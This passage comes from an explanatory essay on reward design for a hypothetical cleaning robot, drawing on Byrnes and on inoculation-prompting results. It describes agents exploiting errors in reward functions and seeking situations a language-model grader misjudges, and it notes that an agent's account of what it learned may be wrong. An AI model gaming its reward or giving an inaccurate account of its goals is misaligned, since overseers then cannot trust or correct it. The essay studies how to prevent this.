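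Another precaution is to limit when the agent learns. According to *Reward Function Design*, an agent that fits its goals too closely to the rewards will exploit errors in them, while an agent that stops learning too early may be left with goals that depend on the order of its experiences. Byrnes thinks people's compassion avoids part of this problem because they learn it from others who are physically present and don't unlearn it when those people are absent. A designer could similarly let the robot update its reward function only when the owner is in the room. The robot wouldn't learn from her absence that spills don't matter, but it would also keep any mistake it made while she was there until she noticed and corrected it.

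### Stating the purpose in words

The robot would have learned more from the sentence "dirty things go in the sink" than from the twenty rewards, because the sentence gives both the missing task and the missing feature. The robot would still have to connect "dirty" with something it can detect, and Byrnes doubts that future agents will find this easy. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that the failures will return in agents that rely more on reinforcement learning, because developers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language. A designer could have a language model read the sentence and calculate the reward, but the agent could then look for situations that the language model misjudges.

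A designer who doesn't know the task can't write that sentence, but they can still explain what the numbers are for. They could tell the robot that its owner grades the state of the flat, that she sometimes makes mistakes, that she may want something nobody has thought of, and that a number the robot sends itself means nothing. Inoculation prompting is similar, since the instruction explains what a reward means without changing the reward. Jose and Stastny's results suggest giving this explanation during training instead of relying on a belief taught beforehand. They also suggest checking what the robot does afterward, because its account of what it has learned may be wrong.
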